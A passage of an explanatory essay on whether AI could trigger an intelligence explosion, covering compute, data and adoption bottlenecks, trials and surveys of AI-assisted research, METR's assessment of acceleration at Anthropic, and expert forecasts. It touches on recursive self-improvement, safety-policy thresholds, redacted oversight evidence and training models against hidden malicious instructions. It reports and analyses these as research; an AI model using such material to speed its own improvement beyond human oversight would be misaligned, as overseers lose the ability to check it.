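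The answers differ because the largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper. If a unit of computing power falls to a hundredth of its old price while the largest model needs a thousand times as many units, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before. Suppose the company also spends a growing share of its budget on computing. Measured by the price per unit, it is switching to something that has become cheaper, as people do with substitutes. But measured by the price of a full-sized experiment, it is spending more on something that has become more expensive, as people do when they cannot manage without it.

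Neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing power. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. This means that the number of large experiments never changes in the second version. When they calculated the price of computing power differently as a check, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements.

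Both researchers later worked with Cunningham on the economics of self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2025 results inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Getting more from each experiment

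Davidson doubts that evidence from factories applies well to AI research. Factory studies usually cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines varies by a factor of about two, whereas research labour might grow by a factor of 100,000 in an intelligence explosion. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

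More intelligent researchers would probably choose better experiments and stop the hopeless ones sooner. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as a company's best employee. The median answer was six times, a gain that would not require any new chips. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and a company's best researchers may achieve more partly because the company gives them more computing power.

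Experiments also need less computing power as software improves. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can test twice as many models of that ability on the same chips. Sceptics reply that the useful experiments are those close to the size of the largest models, and that these grow as fast as the savings. Davidson answers that progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though researchers could run fewer and fewer such experiments because the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Laboratories also hired many more people during that time, who may have made up for the missing experiments, but this would support Davidson's view that research labour can replace experiments.

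A better argument for the sceptics is that some improvements work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that the efficiency of the first stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

ability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. If AI research were like this, a company with a fixed number of chips could invent wonderful algorithms and be unable to use them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have larger computers every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods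 that work without them.

Davidson also argues that AI companies need only one good way around the shortage. They might learn from small experiments, collect better data, or improve the tools around a finished model. He thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 30 times the present speed or higher. At 30 times, a decade of AI progress would take four months. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, in under a year, software improvements alone will advance AI as much as 100,000 times more computing power would.

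A shortage of computing power could prevent a software explosion if large experiments are as necessary as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. If σ is close to 1, the shortage would only limit the explosion's speed, perhaps to one that would still worry most people.

### Chips, electricity and money

Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The computing power used to train leading models has grown faster, four- to fivefold a year since 2010. These rates cannot both continue for long, because the largest training runs would need an ever greater share of the world's chips.

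Electricity may become scarce first. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large in five years. Even if chips did ten times as much computing per watt, they would need about 39 times as much power. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, so growth at this rate would soon require a great many new power stations.

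Developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion.

Better AI can earn more revenue, which helps pay for more computing power, which in turn produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could drive acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but most of what they spend still comes from investors, who could stop funding them before the technology stops improving. The size of the economy also limits how long the loop can last. If an industry's spending were 1 per cent of a country's output and tripled every year, it would reach 81 per cent after four years. Spending could then keep tripling only if the economy grew much faster, which would require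 AI that is useful well outside AI research.

A shortage of computing power might hold AI progress back. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, argue that if the software loop stalls, AI could still design better chips, and robots could eventually build the factories that make them. Progress would start more slowly, since people must first build the factories and power stations, but could then become very fast. On this view, scarce chips and electricity would delay an explosion by years or decades without ruling it out.

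### Data and the fields where nobody can check the answer

AI models still need far more examples than people do. In mathematics and programming, companies can make up for this by training models on answers that a computer has checked, but most other work has no such test.

Transformer reports that Davidson expects AI's need for large amounts of data to be temporary. People learn from far less data, so a better method must exist. Automated researchers could look for it using artificial data and simulated tasks. An AI system that could quickly learn law, video games and drug discovery would probably have found a general way of learning, and would need only a few real examples in each new field.

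Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the shortage of data would slow the loop before it got that far. AI research includes skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge they require is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Even an AI that learns efficiently cannot learn from data that does not exist. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to use them would fail. Many such delays could add several years to the process.

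Peter McIntyre's experience in the industry gives Reed some support. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds simulated tasks for AI companies. Some of these tasks train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. Designing them requires experts in attacking AI systems, and there are very few such experts. McIntyre warned that if you hurry, "you'll just produce slop".

Reed's example is less persuasive for software than for chipmaking. AI companies already have years of code, messages and experimental results from their own researchers, and do not need TSMC's secrets to write better training programs. They also spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the same article, suspects that AI will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field.

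The sceptics' case is stronger for decisions whose results take a long time to appear. A company may train only a few large models a year, so its records contain thousands of examples of fixing a bug but few of choosing the design of a flagship model. Slow learning in fields where results are hard to check would therefore probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, saw no major obstacle in data, algorithms or computing power over the next 12 months, but was not confident in that conclusion.

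### Research judgement

Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. If AI can do everything except this, people will still have to choose what to pursue. By Amdahl's law, if choosing takes up 5 per cent of a project's time today, research can go at most 20 times faster. People would also have more proposals to judge, and might have to approve many they barely understood.

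The evidence on whether AI has this ability is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues mention a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, involving more than 100 researchers, in which AI-generated ideas rated highly compared with human ones. But when Trehan and Chopra had AI attempt research by itself, they found it weak both at choosing what to do and at doing it. Anthropic has compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

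Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good research programme. Geoffrey Hinton and a few colleagues worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought the approach was a dead end. An AI system trained on the field's successes up to the 1990s might well have advised them to stop. But people often misjudge research ideas too, and an AI company with enough chips could have its systems pursue many unpromising ideas at once. Human judgement would limit the speed of research only while it remained better than AI judgement, and the 2026 figure suggests that its advantage is shrinking.

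### From better AI to changes in the world

Faster progress in AI may not bring equally fast progress elsewhere. Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test on animals and people. If AI designed it instantly, patients would still wait eight years. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI could also help by raising the success rate. If it doubled that rate, companies would get twice as many drugs from the same number of trials, but each trial would take just as long.

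The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect delays of this kind in most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they reorganised their factories and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or customers want proof that a product is safe.

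Surveys of businesses fit this view so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. Executives may underestimate a technology that improves this quickly, but their expectations still matter because they decide how soon their companies use it.

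AI could shorten the wait in ways that electric motors could not. Companies already have computers and internet connections, so a new model can reach millions of users in a day. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI systems to become "drop-in remote workers" that join a company much like a new employee. Such a system could read the company's documents, learn its procedures and write any software it needed to fit in. Entrepreneurs could also start new companies around AI without reorganising old ones. The recent rise in one-person firms may be an early sign of this.

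Even with these advantages, a hospital could not use an untested treatment, and people would still have to settle who is to blame when an AI system makes a fatal mistake. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine objections to the idea that AI could make economic growth ten times faster. They found none decisive, but named regulation as one of the main reasons not to be confident it would happen.

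Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that by "normal" they do not mean unimportant or predictable. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people at everything. In a joint essay in late 2025, its writers agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that if AI able to replace people in practically any job arrived and spread within a few years, it would not be a normal technology. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether such AI is close. The comparison with electricity cannot settle that, because AI might be able to redesign a factory itself, which an electric motor could not do.

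Slow adoption would mainly delay the effects of an explosion, but it could also slow AI itself. Companies that sell less AI have less money for chips, so Cunningham and colleagues expect that even small obstacles to deployment would hold back further growth in computing power.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner. A company trying to cure a disease must get every step right, from the first idea to the last trial. A criminal who uses AI to break into the financial system needs to find only one weak link and doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval.

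## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI has begun to improve itself, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. Their researchers would get more done than they could without AI, and their models would improve faster than they used to. Researchers can get more done without models improving faster, so it helps to measure the two separately.

### Trials with programmers

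The most reliable way to find out whether a tool saves time is to assign its use at random. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the ones for which they could use AI. Those tasks took longer than the others, but the programmers believed AI was saving them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points on average.

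METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later results point to a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. They also probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to stay out of the trial. Some programmers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. METR had paid $150 in the first trial, and the lower rate probably contributed to the refusals. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting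 any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Many programmers had also started running several AI agents at once, or working on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

### What people say about their own work

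Surveys are much cheaper than trials and do not require anybody to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The gains of 1.4 to two times that Cunningham and colleagues cited were in the value of the work.

These answers can both be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but might never have bothered with the chart without AI. People who measure their progress by how long their tasks would have taken without AI will therefore overstate how much it has helped them.

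The respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The two studies covered mostly different people doing different work, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could examine published work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

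Anthropic's staff make much larger claims. In April, they put their gain at about four times, as Cunningham and colleagues noted. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double the figure staff had given for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a few months before. These answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

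People can easily agree to a number like this without thinking through what it means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains one interpretation of the April figure. Under this interpretation, Anthropic would find keeping its AI exactly as useful as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without any AI. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as programming. The article describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

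In a May review, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to support Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated research.

### Code, tests and research tasks

Anthropic announced in 2026 that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its products and systems, and that each engineer merges about eight times as much code as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

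Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that the figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he concluded, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. A simple model of this kind shows why. Suppose output is proportional to

code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a is the importance of code. If people do the same amount of other work but write eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of 8^a. That is two if a is one third, and 2.8 if a is one half. But if AI needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, eight times the code is really four times, and the gain for a = 1/3 falls to 1.6. Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

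Anthropic's internal tests also show rapid improvement. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The original code must have been very inefficient to allow a gain that large. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already tuned the code they use to train large models, so AI is unlikely to speed that up 52-fold. Nobody outside the company had audited any of these numbers, which it released days after filing to sell shares to the public.

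In September, Anthropic added an estimate that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the company used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The share could rise without research going any faster, if Claude led tasks that people would have finished just as quickly.

Naam reads OpenAI's records of research tasks as evidence against a speed-up. He sees little change in how often its models succeed without human help, where one would expect a steep rise. His reading is a useful check on the grander claims, but these tasks come from real work, and staff may hand over harder ones as the models improve. Success rates could then stay flat even if the models got much better. A similar problem spoiled METR's second trial, in which programmers chose which tasks to submit.

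### Acceleration without AI researchers

Models' test scores avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on how productive anyone feels. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures in April: the ECI, separate indexes of mathematical ability and of performance on unusual machine-learning problems, and METR's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones.

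Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted individual measures well, so it is unclear whether the trend is exponential, hyperbolic or something else.

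The index based on unusual machine-learning problems showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. There were also few early results, so Epoch AI might have missed a change. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

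Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to a change in how people built models, not to AI doing research. Around 2024, developers began to train models much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers and gave them more computing power for reasoning. One good human idea can therefore make progress two or three times as fast, at least for a while. Someone who saw only the rising scores might mistake this for an intelligence explosion.

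Commercial figures can also mislead, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

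### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

METR avoided that problem by following a single company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far on whether AI progress is speeding up and why. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October.

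They also saw test scores for unreleased models, including three that had finished training between July and October. A company can use a model in its research long before selling it, so public releases give a late and incomplete picture of progress. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's records of them.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's other calculations gave a wide range of answers.

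| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

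The assumptions matter so much because ability has no natural unit. Epoch AI's mathematics index shows how researchers construct such a scale. They give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and choose these numbers to fit the actual results. The chance that the model answers correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance, and one more point of ability raises that to 73 per cent. When a new model solves problems that defeated all its predecessors, its score depends on how much harder those problems are, and researchers have little except the new model's own results to tell them.

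METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from choosing the assumptions and which models to include, so the result looks more precise than it is.

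The estimate of 1.4 is also hard to interpret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, in which case the broader comparison would be misleading instead.

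METR's evidence makes it less likely that the acceleration was only a single jump, with Mythos Preview in the spring. The newer internal models kept up the faster pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Some observers had suspected a single jump, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview might have been unusually large and that progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend.

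The result still applies only to tasks specified well enough for a computer or another language model to grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that Anthropic's models might not have improved as quickly at "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR also saw signs that growth on the index had sometimes understated growth in what models could do in practice.

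### How much of it was due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress was 1.9 times its old rate, AI's share of the 0.9 increase was about 0.7, and without AI the rate would have been nearly 1.2 times the old one. Judging by the improvement of the models, AI would therefore have made research at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive as it would otherwise have been.

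The 80 per cent is a subjective judgement that METR reached partly by ruling out other explanations. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share had grown since. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

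That second account is plausible and fits the increase in code, but Epoch AI's study shows why it is hard to be sure. If Anthropic's researchers had discovered an unusually good training method in early 2026, the models would also have improved faster without extra computing power, and the same researchers would have been using AI all the time. Separating these explanations would require knowing which advances mattered and who or what made them. METR had some information of this kind but could not publish most of it.

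Claude mainly worked as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Claude led a quarter of its research, since a model can lead many small projects without producing a major advance. The doubling therefore happened while people were still making the most important decisions.

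### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages for the company, but the public cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous. He acknowledged that the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell how much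 each motive influenced the decision.

METR is more independent than a company's own staff, but not fully independent. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

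An episode from August shows why outside access is still useful. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that month that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this judgement than before, because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR also read the private version. Brinsa writes that the central estimate there was just under two, and that Anthropic considered it more likely too high than too low but thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

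"Not yet two" and "about two" both fairly describe 1.97, but they give readers very different impressions. METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for this kind of speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who believed by November that Anthropic had also passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

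### How twelve times can become two

Anthropic's staff say they are 12 times as productive, but METR thinks the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Both estimates could be roughly right, because one person's productivity gain shrinks at several stages before it affects the finished model. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Stage | Gain |
|---|---|
| People do their tasks faster | 12 times |
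| Their work is worth more, but many of the extra tasks are minor | 5 times |
| More research labour produces more ideas, with λ at 0.5 | 2.2 times |
| Better ideas supply half of the models' progress | 1.6 times |

The drop from 12 to five reflects the difference between speed and value in METR's survey. The next drop comes from λ, which measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, five times the labour produces only about 2.2 (√5) times as many ideas. An experiment that takes an afternoon to program may still take a week to run, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

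Finally, models improve through larger training runs as well as better ideas. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace while ideas arrive 2.2 times as fast, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.2, or 1.6 times its old rate. Only very generous assumptions would bring that figure anywhere near 12.

The last stage also makes METR's finding more impressive. If half of the progress came from larger training runs, and that half did not speed up, then the other half must have tripled in speed for the overall rate to double. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because it would require a large increase in some input other than computing power. AI assistance is an obvious candidate for that input.

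### Why a doubled rate is not yet self-sustaining

Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on an index and now gain 30. If they keep gaining 30 a year, progress is faster than before but no longer accelerating. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the yearly gain would keep rising, from 30 to perhaps 40 and then 60, even if the company stopped hiring people and buying chips.

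METR's assessment cannot test this, because Anthropic did neither. METR ruled out *faster growth* in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but the company's computing power and staff both kept growing. The doubled rate also does not show whether each further point on the index makes research about 15 per cent more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires. The record of faster progress covers only one year, so it could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single shift from one steady rate to a faster one, like the shift Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared.

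METR nevertheless sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, partly because it found no clear bottleneck for the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If AI does begin to make important advances in training without human help, staff time would limit research less, because a company could pursue more ideas than its staff could direct.

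The next doubling may be harder to detect than the last. Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, so those tests cannot register much further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models published on 20 November, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of the speed of its progress, including where it stands against the thresholds in its safety policy.

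## How likely do forecasters think an intelligence explosion is?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, estimated about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year. That spring, the median member of an expert panel had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less demanding standard, around 2050 if it came this century. Such forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters define the event differently and attach different conditions, but some of the disagreement is real.

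### Earlier predictions

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Heinz von Foerster's population curve, which was supposed to reach infinity on 13 November 2026, had failed decades before that date.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. He was right about 2005, and the rest of the forecast is open until the end of 2030. His summary makes a looser prediction, that people would have the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, and the prediction failed unless "means" is read very broadly.

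Vinge based his dates largely on the growth of computing power. Most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority thought the machines of that time might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in a 2024 book. Neither date has passed. There are too few predictions, and most are still open, so we can't tell whether believers in the Singularity usually set their dates too early.

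Recent forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, along with "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

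The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave 81 per cent and another quarter only 30 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on one of these problems, and in November an Anthropic researcher claimed a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. If either claim holds up, AI will have solved one 14 years before 2040. That would not prove a 30 per cent forecast wrong, but hardly anyone who gave that answer can have thought a solution likely in 2026.

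### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median respondent thought there was an "about even chance" that this argument was broadly correct. The researchers answered before ChatGPT was released, so the result reflects what they thought then. AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, most recently in an edition published in September 2026.

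The forecast is also conditional, so a researcher could think the argument probably correct but expect AI to need another century before it can do nearly all research. The median respondent in 2022 also gave a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching a roughly human level. That would be an enormous change, but thirty years is much longer than an explosion takes in most descriptions.

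The next edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. They collectively gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, assuming nothing disrupts science, but the date for a 50 per cent chance that every occupation could be fully automated was 2116. The two dates ought to be close together, since a job is made up of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the equivalent forecast in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field.

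### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and asked them to explain their reasoning. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

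Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power was the constraint mentioned most often, coming up in 11 interviews. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of these expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work. One former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The more sceptical participants replied that AI companies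 have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Strong believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would widen the gap even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. These explanations are all plausible, so neither group's opinion is neutral evidence.

Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but this share may not hold across the field. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, and they found ten of the 25 through recommendations or professional contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. They do not claim a consensus.

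### The expert panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. AGI meant a system better than 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

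Someone who holds both of the median expert's views gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent). The date by which they give it a 50 per cent chance is therefore later than 2050.

Some of the panel's experts explained in an earlier survey why they expected slower change than Silicon Valley does. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes one who wrote that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". Another thought that areas AI had not yet mastered would slow its effects elsewhere. These are good reasons to expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly, but they are less relevant to AI research, where the people building the systems know the job very well.

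### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It became famous for its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025. Many newspapers reported that the group was confident superintelligence would arrive in 2027. The group denies this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

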